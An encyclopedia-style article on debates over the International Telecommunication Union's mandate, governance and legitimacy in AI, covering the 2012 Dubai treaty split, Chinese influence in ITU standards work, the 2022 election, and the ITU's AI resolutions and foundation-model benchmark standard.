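# Debates over the ITU's role and legitimacy in global AI governance

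## What the ITU may do, and how it began work on AI

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. European states founded it in 1865 to make their telegraph systems work together, and it has been a UN specialized agency since 1948. The ITU, based in Geneva, allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes technical standards for networks and helps poorer countries build them. Since 2017 it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). It runs an annual AI summit, writes AI standards and helps coordinate the AI work of other UN bodies.

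Governments, companies and internet organizations disagree about whether the ITU should have a role in governing AI. Part of the dispute is about AI itself, but much of it is an older one about how far a telecommunications agency run by governments should reach into computing and the internet.

### Who belongs and who votes

According to Digital Watch's *International Telecommunication Union*, the ITU has 194 member states and, unusually for a UN agency, over 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations as members. Only the states can vote, and the ITU constitution gives each of them one vote at every world conference, sector assembly and study group meeting. Companies and other organizations can pay to join one of the ITU's three sectors. These "Sector Members" may chair that sector's meetings and take part in adopting technical standards.

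| Sector | Work | Main conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiocommunication (ITU-R) | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits | World Radiocommunication Conference, every three to four years |
| Standardization (ITU-T) | Technical standards, known as Recommendations | World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, every four years |
| Development (ITU-D) | Technical help for developing countries | World Telecommunication Development Conference, every four years |

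The Plenipotentiary Conference sits above the sectors and meets every four years. It sets policy and budget, elects the secretary-general, passes resolutions that direct the ITU's work, and can amend the constitution. A Council of a quarter of the member states governs between conferences. Delegations from 179 states attended the latest Plenipotentiary in Doha in November 2026, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

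Companies and civil society groups attend that conference as observers. They cannot vote, generally hold no chair positions and get few chances to speak in the main meetings, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, is itself a Sector Member. The one way around these limits is for a government to include people from companies or civil society in its own delegation.

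The ITU also holds a world conference on international telecommunications, which can rewrite the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on telecommunication services that cross borders. The conference rarely meets, and its last meeting, in 2012, went badly.

### What Article 1 covers

The ITU's purposes, set out in Article 1 of its constitution, include cooperation among states "for the improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds", technical assistance for developing countries, worldwide standardization of telecommunications, and studies and recommendations on "telecommunication matters". The article does not mention AI or use the phrase "information and communication technologies" (ICTs).

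An annex defines telecommunication as the transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds "or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. "Intelligence" has its telegraph-era meaning here, roughly news or information, and does not refer to AI.

According to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024* (2024), the ITU has taken on more and more information and communication technology (ICT) policy since 1998, mainly through resolutions of its Plenipotentiary Conference. More than a dozen titles in the ITU's *Collection of the basic texts adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference 2023* (2023) use the phrase "telecommunications/information and communication technologies" or something close to it. Their subjects include climate change, disaster relief and e-health.

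The argument over the ITU's mandate depends on how broadly one reads the term "telecommunications/ICT." A narrow reading covers technology for communicating, so the ITU may deal with AI that manages a network, compresses video or monitors the radio spectrum. A broad reading treats an AI model as a piece of information technology like any other, so the ITU may also take up AI in medicine, farming or ethics. The broad reading has one basis in Article 1, which gives the ITU the purpose of promoting "a broader approach" to telecommunications in an economy and society that depend on information. But the ITU is to do this by cooperating with other organizations, which suggests working with them more than leading them.

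States could settle the matter by amending the constitution. An amendment must be proposed eight months ahead and approved by two-thirds of the delegations with a vote, and the Internet Society expected no such change at Doha. A resolution is much easier to pass, but its legal basis is weaker because the Plenipotentiary can set policies for fulfilling the purposes in Article 1, which is different from adding new purposes. States that disagree about what the constitution permits can negotiate or go to arbitration. In practice, the ITU's mandate probably extends about as far as its members agree to let it.

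### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, unchanged since 1988. The United States wanted to keep the internet out of the regulations altogether. The head of its delegation, Terry Kramer, said the Americans had not come to Dubai expecting to discuss it.

The dispute began over a resolution on internet governance that was not part of the treaty. In the early hours of 13 December, the chairman, Mohamed Al Ghanim, asked for a "sense of the room" on the resolution. Delegates raised their name plates, and he declared that a majority had adopted it. Ermert (2012), in *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*, noted that the ITU normally decides by consensus and that its secretary-general had said it would do so in Dubai. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain registered reservations.

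Delegates then voted formally to add a line to the treaty's preamble recognizing the right of states to access international telecommunication services. Opponents had argued that human rights belong to individuals and that the ITU was not the place to create new ones for governments. The vote ended any chance of general agreement. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new treaty, 89 did. The 55 that did not included the United States, the European Union's members and Japan, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. They could remain under the old regulations.

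The new treaty's wording was fairly mild. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) quotes a provision that the regulations "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications", and the clauses on network security and spam commit states only to "endeavour" to act. DW's *New telecom rules worry US* (2012) reported that the United States and others still thought the rules would encourage censorship. The way the conference proceeded probably did more lasting damage than the treaty's wording, because a majority pushed through a non-binding text on a subject that a large bloc had refused to discuss, in a body that had promised consensus. An ITU resolution on AI is also a non-binding text on a neighbouring subject, and people who remember Dubai read it with that episode in mind.

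The treaty itself is also still disputed. The Internet Society opposes another treaty conference because it could revive the 2012 split and lead to treaty rules on the internet. Two days before the Doha Plenipotentiary opened, a group of African states filed a proposal to change how the ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals there would have reopened treaty talks or ended the review.

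### Authority, competence, representation

Arguments about the ITU and AI often mix three separate claims: that it has the legal authority to act, that it has the technical competence, and that it fairly represents the people affected. Establishing one does little to establish the others. For example, the member states could vote to have the ITU certify AI models as safe, but the vote would not give it any more engineers able to do the work.

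To defend its authority to work on AI, ITU (2025), a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, relied on two UN General Assembly resolutions and Resolution 214, the AI resolution that ITU members adopted in Bucharest in 2022. These are a reasonable basis for its work since 2022, but they do not cover the first five years of its AI work, when the ITU had only Article 1 and its general ICT resolutions to rely on.

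Gregory Francis of the consultancy Access Partnership wrote in a 2024 CircleID post, *The UN's AI Leadership*, that the ITU had just taken on the coordination of AI safety in the way monarchs are proclaimed, with powerful people attending the coronation and not objecting. Francis did not mind the role, and compared it to the UN's work on nuclear and air safety, but worried that coordination tends towards regulation and that the ITU can call treaty conferences. The Internet Society takes a more restrictive position. It supports ITU studies of AI that stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate the work of other standards bodies and UN processes.

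The ITU has a good claim to competence in a limited area of AI. Its 2025 submission describes work on AI for running networks, monitoring spectrum, predicting how radio waves travel and producing broadcasts, and on measuring the emissions of AI systems. A telecommunications agency should know about most of this, but very little of it bears on whether a general-purpose model is safe. Anthony Rutkowski, commenting under Francis's post, judged the ITU more harshly. He wrote that its role in ICTs has long been shrinking "because only a handful of countries participate and the work occurs elsewhere", though he gave no figures. Similarly, the Internet Society thinks internet protocols are best developed in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can take part without membership or a fee.

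Representation looks like the ITU's greatest strength, but it is also where the ITU is most open to attack. Nearly every government in the world has a seat and an equal vote. The ITU argues that its AI meetings bring developing countries into discussions that will shape their digital future. Hamadoun Touré, its secretary-general in 2012, made a similar argument about Dubai, saying that the states that had signed represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. But after the late-night vote, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, described the ITU as an agency "where only governments have a real voice".

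These two positions are compatible. The ITU represents governments very well, but it represents everyone else mostly through their governments. That indirect representation is worth a good deal in some countries and almost nothing in others. Representation also depends on which part of the ITU makes the decision. Companies can help write and adopt standards within a sector, but they attend the Plenipotentiary Conference, which decides how wide the ITU's mandate should be, only as observers.

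### AI for Good and the first AI work

The ITU's work on AI began in 2017 with AI for Good, an annual summit in Geneva that it runs with other UN agencies. Unlike the Dubai meeting, the summit is not a treaty conference, and it gives the ITU no power over anyone. The ITU says its aim since 2017 has been to find practical uses of AI for global problems, which falls well short of proposing to govern the technology.

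The summit later grew, and by 2025 it had more than 50 UN partners and included a day on AI governance, which ministers attended. This kind of growth concerns critics who worry that the ITU could gain a mandate because people attend the summit. The summit also contributed to the ITU's standards work. For example, a group on medical AI came out of the May 2018 summit.

### From focus group to Recommendation

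ITU-T writes its standards in study groups, standing committees that each cover a technical field. When a subject is new, or when most experts on it are outside the ITU, a study group can first set up a focus group, which is temporary and open to non-members but cannot adopt standards. The focus group's reports go back to the study group, whose members may turn them into a draft Recommendation and normally approve it by consensus. If they cannot agree, the draft can go to the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, where member states may adopt it by majority vote. An adopted Recommendation is voluntary unless a state writes it into national law or a contract requires it.

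Study Group 16, then the ITU's committee on multimedia, created the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health at a meeting in Ljubljana on 20 July 2018 (ITU, *FG-AI4H Terms of Reference*, 2018). Its partner was the World Health Organization (WHO), which hosted the first meeting that September. By January 2020 the group had also met in Shanghai, Zanzibar, New Delhi and Brasília, among other places. Participation was free and open to all, which made the group much easier to join than the Plenipotentiary.

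One can fairly ask why a multimedia committee should handle medical AI. The definition of telecommunication hardly covers software that reads a scan on a hospital's own computer, because the software transmits nothing. The broad reading does cover it, and the members already had a resolution on ICT applications for e-health. The ITU brought in the WHO for medical expertise. When the group set up a working group on ethics in January 2020, for instance, a WHO official, Andreas Reis, chaired it, according to the meeting report by ITU (2020).

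ITU's briefing *Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2019) said machine learning could diagnose disease earlier and at negligible cost. But buyers and regulators had no common way of telling a good product from a bad one. Researchers working on symptom checkers (programs that ask patients questions and suggest a diagnosis) took part in the group. Their paper, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, explains that they joined because AI systems like theirs had no agreed process of assessment like the one for new drugs.

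The focus group wanted to supply one by benchmarking, or running different developers' models on comparable test cases and scoring them by the same measures. It assigned each medical problem, such as radiotherapy or symptom checking, to a "topic group", and gave questions common to all the problems, such as ethics, to working groups. There were 20 topic groups by autumn 2020, according to ITU's *Report of the 10th meeting (Meeting J) of the Focus Group* (2020).

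The symptom-checker group was open to developers, and *Online Symptom Checkers* records that Ada, Healthily, Babylon and Buoy Health took part. These companies knew the technology, but they were also helping to design the test for their own products. One safeguard is to keep the test cases from them. The paper cites a British proposal for a national set of real patient histories "not shared with suppliers". It also warned that any such process would have to keep up with products that change quickly.

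The focus group took longer than planned. Study Group 16 had given it two years, then extended its life to September 2022. According to ITU's *Report of the 12th meeting (Meeting L) of the Focus Group* (2021), the group was reviewing 24 deliverables and sub-deliverables in May 2021. These documents were meant for others to build on and included an overview and a common vocabulary for AI in health. ITU's *List of FG-AI4H deliverables* (2022), drawn up after a September 2022 meeting in Helsinki, still described them as planned. The group closed on 30 September 2023, after more than five years.

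By then, the ITU, the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched the focus group's successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, at the AI for Good summit on 5 July 2023, according to ITU's *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*.

There is little evidence that the benchmark ever became a Recommendation. When the ITU described its AI standards work to the UN commission in 2025, it reported that the Global Initiative had restructured, adopted a roadmap and was promoting "standardized guidelines", but it named no adopted standard that came from the focus group. A smaller part of the group's work may have become a standard, but the ITU is unlikely to have left out an agreed international test for medical AI, which would have been its strongest example.

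## Houlin Zhao's years in office and the 2022 election

AI for Good and the focus group on medical AI both began under Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who was the ITU's secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. He had run the agency's standardization bureau from 1999 to 2006 and then spent eight years as deputy secretary-general, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhao Houlin*. Member states elected him in Busan in 2014 and re-elected him in Dubai in 2018.

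During Zhao's second term, critics in the United States accused him of using the office to help China. Their evidence came from his public remarks and from proposals on facial recognition and the design of the internet that Chinese companies had made in the ITU's study groups. The remarks reflect Zhao's conduct more directly than the proposals do, because a secretary-general chooses his own words, signs partnership agreements and oversees staff, but does not write or approve technical standards.

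### Huawei and the Belt and Road

In 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep the Chinese equipment maker Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that China could use the equipment for espionage. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that April that there was "no proof so far". *Huawei allegations driven by politics not evidence* (Miles, 2019), a Reuters article, reported that he said Huawei should have an equal chance to bid and that blacklisting it without evidence was unfair. He added that nobody had brought a proposal on 5G security to the ITU's security study group, which included an official from the US Department of Homeland Security. He also said that Huawei "has to follow all security standards", according to The National's *UN's ITU says no evidence Huawei 5G equipment poses security concerns*.

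The same month, Zhao gave an interview about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The ITU had signed an agreement with China in 2017 to help countries strengthen their networks, and Zhao thought a further deal with the Export-Import Bank of China "highly likely". In China Daily's *ITU vows to join hands with China*, he called the initiative an "express train" that countries could board to develop along with China. His reasons were mostly financial. The ITU was always short of project funds, and networks in very poor areas rarely earn a return, so he hoped other countries would follow China and invest more.

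Schaefer, Cheng and Kitchen (2020), in *Chinese Leadership Corrupts Another U.N. Organization*, argued that these remarks broke Zhao's oath of office, in which ITU officials swear to act "with the interest of the Union only in view" and to take no instructions from any government. The article makes a significant mistake in saying that Zhao dismissed American concerns as a "loser's attitude", a phrase Reuters had attributed to Huawei. The Heritage Foundation (2022), the think tank that employed all three, later added that Zhao had institutionalized the ITU's ties with Beijing and increased the number of Chinese staff.

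Zhao had a reasonable point about Huawei, since the head of a standards agency can ask for evidence before a company loses its market. But the ITU does not vet equipment, and he did not need to take sides between his home country and another member. The "express train" remark is harder to defend because he was promoting one member's foreign policy, though he could have answered that Chinese money for networks was in the ITU's interest. Both remarks show poor judgement in someone whose neutrality was already in question, but neither shows that he took instructions from Beijing.

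### The facial recognition draft

In September 2017 the state-owned operator China Telecom sent Study Group 16, the ITU's multimedia committee, a *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017). The project, which the committee registered that November, attracted little public attention until December 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported on leaked drafts. ZTE and the camera maker Dahua were also among the companies proposing surveillance standards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

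The draft on facial recognition required systems to store people's facial features in a database, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Its suggested uses included police checks in public places, confirming employees' attendance at work, and checking the local population against a national list of fugitives. Human rights lawyers said this went beyond technical specification into policy. ITIF, an American technology think tank, noted in *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that such a database could be used for ethnic profiling, a serious concern given China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs.

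Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, describes how governments responded to the draft. In spring 2020 the European Commission objected that it had no safeguards for privacy or personal data and that EU countries could not implement it. China wanted to use the ITU's faster "alternative" approval process, but the Commission asked for the traditional one, which applies to Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications. The United States, Canada and Australia shared the Commission's concerns and questioned whether the ITU had a mandate to set such norms. Romania argued that ethical limits had to come before any standard.

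The draft moved to the traditional process that year. China Telecom tried again in December 2020, at a meeting chaired by one of its own employees, but 20 EU states, Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan objected. The study group stopped work on the draft in April 2021, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), so it never became a Recommendation.

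The ITU did adopt other surveillance standards. Its *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) covers searching video, detecting events and "status prediction". By the time the study group renewed its mandate for this work, 14 major Recommendations on visual surveillance and related systems were in force, according to ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*. Another draft, ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), shared two editors with the one on faces. It stayed on the faster process and was still open when the 2022–2024 study period ended. Some of this work probably concerns ordinary matters such as how cameras and servers connect. Still, Western governments blocked the most notorious draft without ending the ITU's work on surveillance standards.

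### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules networks use to address and forward data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains it and has extended it piece by piece for decades. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU study a replacement they called New IP. They wanted ITU-T to take responsibility for "a top-down design for the future network", according to ETNO, the association of European telecommunications operators.

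This was a request to begin studies, accompanied by a Huawei presentation, not a draft standard. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) describes the main ideas as variable-length addresses, data packets carrying "contracts" that equipment along the route would enforce, and many separate networks joined by gateways. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, warned that any router along the way could see which user was doing what. Huawei acknowledged that it envisaged a "shut-off protocol", which it said a network under attack would use to ask the attacker's network to stop the traffic.

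The proposal went first to the advisory group that reviews ITU-T's priorities, which sent it to every study group for comment. ITU's *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) gives an Ericsson email address for the advisory group's chairman, so this step is poor evidence of Chinese control.

The IETF's *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020) disputed the technical case for New IP. The sponsors had said the existing network was designed only for telephones and computers. The IETF answered that billions of other devices already used it, and that its own work on satellite links went back to 1999. It warned that replacing the network wholesale would create "network islands", and noted that nobody had formally submitted the idea to it.

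The sponsors then renamed the project "Future Vertical Communication Networks" and put four questions to Study Groups 11 and 13, which deal with protocols and future networks. In November 2020 Chinese companies filed a paper asserting, in its title, "fundamental differences" from New IP. In ITU's *New IP, Future Vertical Communication Networks or similar proposals* (2020), European governments, joined by the mobile industry association GSMA, ETNO and Europe's internet address registry, still called the questions a renaming of New IP. They objected that the plan would duplicate the IETF's work, add points of failure and impose heavy costs on developing countries.

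About 100 Chinese participants attended a Study Group 13 meeting on 11 December 2020, according to Wouters, and Burundi spoke in support of New IP on behalf of ten African countries. All EU members, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed it. Both study groups rejected the proposed study questions that month, so the ITU neither adopted a New IP standard nor agreed to study one.

Similar proposals kept appearing. Badran (2022), in *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, a presentation for the Internet Society, lists a 2021 proposal for "polymorphic networking" and later ones in the groups on security and the environment. But the alarm was selective. *Geopolitics of digital standards* points out that a European standards body was working on its own non-IP network, which was also incompatible with the current internet but received far less attention.

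### Testing the charge of capture

China's presence in ITU-T grew enormously. *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted who held posts in the study groups and their working parties in two periods. The rapporteurs in the table are experts who each lead work on a particular question.

| Period | US chairs and vice-chairs | US rapporteurs | Chinese chairs and vice-chairs | Chinese rapporteurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
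| 2001–2004 | 22 | 60 | 1 | 3 |
| 2017–2020 | 5 | 16 | 25 | 89 |

Zhao's career does not explain these numbers very well. He was running the standardization bureau in 2001–2004, when China held almost no posts. The International Organization for Standardization also had a Chinese president from 2015 to 2018, yet in 2021 China held only about 9% of its committee secretariats, behind Germany, the United States, Japan, France and Britain. The leader's nationality seems to matter less than who sends people to the meetings.

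Chinese authorities reportedly paid companies up to a million yuan (about $155,000) a year for leading standards work in major bodies. Meanwhile, Western companies cut back their participation in ITU-T, and Chinese companies largely filled posts that Western companies no longer wanted. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* noted that Western companies participated heavily in other bodies, including the IETF. In 2021 the ITU still had 118 American member organizations, compared with 86 Chinese ones.

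Chairs and rapporteurs have some power because they frame the questions and run the meetings. But the objectors won on both facial recognition and New IP under the consensus rule, whereas a captured agency would have approved at least one of them. Wouters uses the term "corporate capture" more broadly, to include company employees acting for governments and states putting corporate interests first. The ITU has a real problem by that definition, but Wouters acknowledges that Western states and companies have long worked together in standards bodies too.

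The ITU's consensus process protects people only if a participant objects. The ITU had the facial recognition draft for two years before it leaked, and outsiders could not read it because ITU-T gives draft documents only to members. This weakness in the ITU's procedures predates Zhao's term as secretary-general and does not depend on China. In 2012, the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, a way of examining the contents of internet traffic. The standard included an option to inspect encrypted traffic and, in ITIF's view, barely acknowledged the risk to privacy.

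ITIF also argues that a bad standard would do limited harm, because ITU standards are voluntary and one that major markets rejected would be worth little. This is true for the United States or Germany, but less so for a country without the resources to write its own standards. The *Financial Times* reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are also expected to base their technical regulations on international standards, which most people take to include the ITU's. A voluntary standard can therefore become binding where people are least able to contest it.

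ITIF also complains that the ITU as an institution did not push back on New IP. Zhao could have said publicly that the IETF was the right place for the proposal. But decisions to block members' proposals belong to the members, not the secretary-general, and Zhao's critics are unlikely to have wanted him to have that power. They had a better case on partnerships and staffing, which a secretary-general does influence.

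### The contest in Bucharest

Zhao could not run for a third term, and two candidates sought to replace him at the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, had worked at the ITU for decades and headed its development bureau. Rashid Ismailov was a former Russian deputy communications minister who had also worked for Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. Bogdan-Martin campaigned on connecting everyone to the internet and on partnerships with companies and other organizations. Ismailov also promised to narrow the digital divide and spoke of making communications technology more humane.

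The candidates' platforms differed less than the positions of the governments backing them. In a February 2022 joint statement, Russia and China called for the ITU to have a larger role in internet governance and defended each state's right to regulate its "national segment" of the internet. The United States wanted companies, engineers and civil society to continue taking part alongside governments. Many observers therefore treated the election as a choice between state control and multistakeholder governance.

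On 29 September 2022 Bogdan-Martin won 139 of the 172 votes cast, against 25 for Ismailov, and became the first woman to lead the ITU. Support for the American view of the internet cannot alone explain the margin. Of the ITU's 193 members, 89 had signed the Dubai treaty that the United States rejected in 2012. At least 35 of Bogdan-Martin's votes must have come from these signatories, even if all 104 other members voted for her.

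Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier also makes the result harder to interpret. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion, almost the same number as later voted for Bogdan-Martin. The ITU's ballot was secret, so nobody can tell how far the two groups overlapped, but many delegations probably had reasons to reject a Russian candidate that had little to do with internet governance.

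The 2022 election did answer the complaint about Zhao himself, because a new secretary-general could review agreements with China, change hiring and avoid endorsing any member's projects. It did not open draft standards to the public or bring Western companies back to the study groups, and Chinese experts have held leading posts in the ITU's AI standards work since 2025. It also did not settle the question of neutrality. Washington campaigned for Zhao's American successor, whom members re-elected in 2026. If Zhao's ties to Beijing were a fair subject for scrutiny, so are the successor's ties to Washington.

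### What Resolution 214 allows

The Bucharest conference also adopted the ITU's first Plenipotentiary resolution on AI. Some members had wanted one at the 2018 conference in Dubai, but none was adopted. The 2022 text combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with another from European administrations, according to Anthony Rutkowski's CircleID article *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Governments that had resisted a wider role for the ITU thus wrote much of its AI mandate, probably because they preferred a narrow text to leaving the subject open. The United States nevertheless tried to rewrite the mandate in 2026.

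The ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) tells the agency to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" and to foster networks on which people can deploy AI, both "within its mandate and core competencies". It directs the secretary-general to focus the agency's AI work on building networks that support AI and on using AI to make networks more efficient, and to report to the Council every year. The resolution mentions studies, information-sharing and capacity building. It refers to AI standards only when describing other organizations' work, and does not mention AI governance, safety, ethics or human rights.

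The resolution also names others already working on AI, including the UN's educational and cultural agency UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a joint committee of two international standards bodies. It recognizes the WHO's role in e-health. These references make it difficult to read the resolution as putting the ITU in charge, though they don't bar it from working on those subjects.

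Under one wider instruction, the secretary-general is to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, "such as through the AI for Good platform". A summit session on AI in farming or medicine fits this instruction, even if it has nothing to do with running a network. The instruction gives the ITU a basis for bringing people together to discuss these subjects, but not for setting rules.

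The main limit in Resolution 214, the phrase "within its mandate", is weaker than it looks because it does not settle the dispute between the narrow and broad readings of that mandate. In describing its surveillance work, ITU calls a video surveillance system "a telecommunication system". By that definition, China Telecom's facial recognition draft concerned AI related to telecommunications, so Resolution 214 would not clearly have ruled it out. About 25 governments stopped the draft by attending and refusing to agree to it.

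## AI standards and the overlap with UNESCO and the UN human rights office, 2023 to 2026

Resolution 214 mentioned AI standards only as the work of other organizations, although the ITU's study groups were already writing some. ITU members gave the study groups' work an explicit basis in October 2024, at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi.

### Resolution 101

Under ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024), the study groups are to keep applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs when they write Recommendations, guidelines and assessment procedures, and to update their AI Recommendations as the technology changes. The resolution's examples include network management, energy use, reliability, security and the Internet of Things. The head of the standardization bureau is also to help developing countries implement international standards on AI in telecommunications. Resolution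 101 therefore mainly added standards and their implementation to what Resolution 214 covered.

The proposals for a resolution on AI standards at the ITU's 2024 standardization assembly in New Delhi came from Asia-Pacific states, from a regional group of Russia and other former Soviet states, and jointly from Australia, Canada and the United States. According to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), several proposals suggested a broad scope for AI standards, but the assembly settled on AI that supports telecommunications/ICTs. The African and Arab groups sponsored other resolutions, including one on digital public infrastructure, but not the one on AI. The ITU often presents its AI work as a service to developing countries. Many Asia-Pacific states are developing countries, but Africa and the Arab states are also among the main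 regions this work is meant to serve.

In its 2025 submission to the UN science commission, the ITU cited Resolution 101 as evidence of its "recognized role in establishing trusted AI standards". That description goes further than the resolution, which recognizes an ITU role in telecommunications/ICT standards and notes that many other bodies write standards for AI.

The study groups have not kept closely to the narrow scope either. The assembly can set formal limits, but the groups work on whatever their members propose. The catalogue of the AI Standards Hub, a British project, lists ITU standards from March 2025 on AI that detects drivers' behaviour, AI that writes code for multimedia applications, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* describes performance tests for AI chips and computing clusters. All of these fit the broad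 reading of "telecommunications/ICT", but few fit the narrow one.

### What the ITU counts

By March 2026 the ITU had "over 470 AI standards and related publications in development or published", according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). This count includes drafts, which may never be approved, and publications that are not standards. Four months earlier the ITU had used the same number for "AI standards" alone. A 2024 ITU presentation gave a more useful breakdown, with a separate figure for standards in force.

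| Date | Figure | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Around 100 | AI-related standards in force |
| 2024 | Over 220 | AI standards published or under development |
| November 2025 | Over 470 | AI standards published or in development |
| March 2026 | Over 470 | AI standards and related publications, published or in development |

The total number of AI standards, including drafts, roughly doubled in under two years, from 220 to 470, on the closest comparison. Comparing 470 with 100 would suggest that it almost quintupled. If the share in force stayed the same as in 2024, the ITU would now have a little over 200 AI standards in force, about 5% of the roughly 4,000 standards it had in force in 2024.

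A large part of the total comes from Study Group 21, the multimedia committee, which has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations. The ITU formed it by merging another committee with Study Group 16, where the medical AI and facial recognition projects had started.

None of these figures measures how many people use the standards. The ITU's March 2026 report lists many activities, such as AI workshops that trained 253 people from 16 Asia-Pacific countries, but gives almost no information about which companies or governments apply its AI standards. There are a few signs of use. The 2024 presentation described ITU standards for authenticating voice calls as a defence against AI-generated impersonation. The RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) describes a Central Asian "sandbox" for testing AI, which the group of former Soviet states is building with two Russian universities, but does not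 name the standards the group uses.

Network operators can adopt a standard without announcing it, so actual use may well be higher than reported. The ITU could find out more through the database of AI standards it launched in July 2025 with other partners and ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for industrial and electrical standards. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), entries can include examples of how people have used a standard. The database listed over 800 publications by March 2026, and a count of those with a documented use would be more informative than another total.

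### A benchmark for foundation models

The most ambitious of the new standards is Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models. These are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) sets requirements for a model's understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Testers can score a model automatically or by hand. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* adds that tests should include multiple-choice and open-ended questions at different levels of difficulty.

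F.748.44 is a specification for a test, so somebody still has to write the questions, choose the languages and decide what counts as a good answer.

Study Group 21 approved it quickly. According to ITU's record, the project was first registered in June 2024 and approved on 16 March 2025 under the faster "alternative" process. The European Commission had objected to the use of that process for facial recognition, but nobody seems to have objected this time. The record lists no supporting members and no liaison with other standards bodies.

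It names four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers. A Chinese report on AI standards by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) credits a Wang Yuntao at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, and a Liu Qing at China Telecom's research institute. They may be two of the editors, but matching names are weak evidence.

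At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, the standard's backers launched an international initiative to turn it into a working test system, which they described as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that CAICT leads the effort. At a summit workshop on 8 July, listed by Future Ethics (2026), participants were still discussing which indicators to use and how to develop the system together.

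One of the standard's two obvious gaps is safety, which is not among the six qualities. A companion standard, F.748.77, added security to a general framework for assessing foundation models, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. The ITU's security committee, Study Group 17, has started work on separate guidelines for a security benchmark.

The other gap is between the pace of standards work and the pace of AI development. Participants at an ITU workshop in 2025 pointed out that developers now update models weekly, so a certificate issued once a year is soon out of date. Even F.748.44, which was fast for a standard, took about nine months from registration to approval. The participants also observed that most existing benchmarks measure accuracy or speed, with little attention to rare but dangerous failures or to a model's social influence.

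### Robots, agents and Chinese institutions

The 2026 summit also featured two new focus groups. One deals with embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines in the physical world. Its leaders are Chinese, and it was due to meet next in Hangzhou.

The other is about how to identify an AI agent and whoever it acts for. Agents can impersonate people or make decisions nobody authorized, and companies have mostly improvised their own safeguards. The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) reported that the group would meet first in Paris in November 2026 and then in Geneva in January 2027. China already has national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact, so its experts came with a draft answer. But the backers include the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea, as well as Huawei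 and China Mobile.

The ITU has a much better claim to setting standards for AI agents than for robots. Agents from different companies need a common way to prove their identity across networks, and the ITU has done similar work. Its X.509 standard defines the digital certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. Robots may need networks too, but other standards bodies largely handle their safety and mechanical design.

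Chinese institutions now lead or help lead much of this work, as they did in the study groups under Zhao. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the American company Broadcom who chairs Study Group 17, complained at the summit that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of the Chinese, "they have planned it, they have organized themselves."

### Can a benchmark be neutral?

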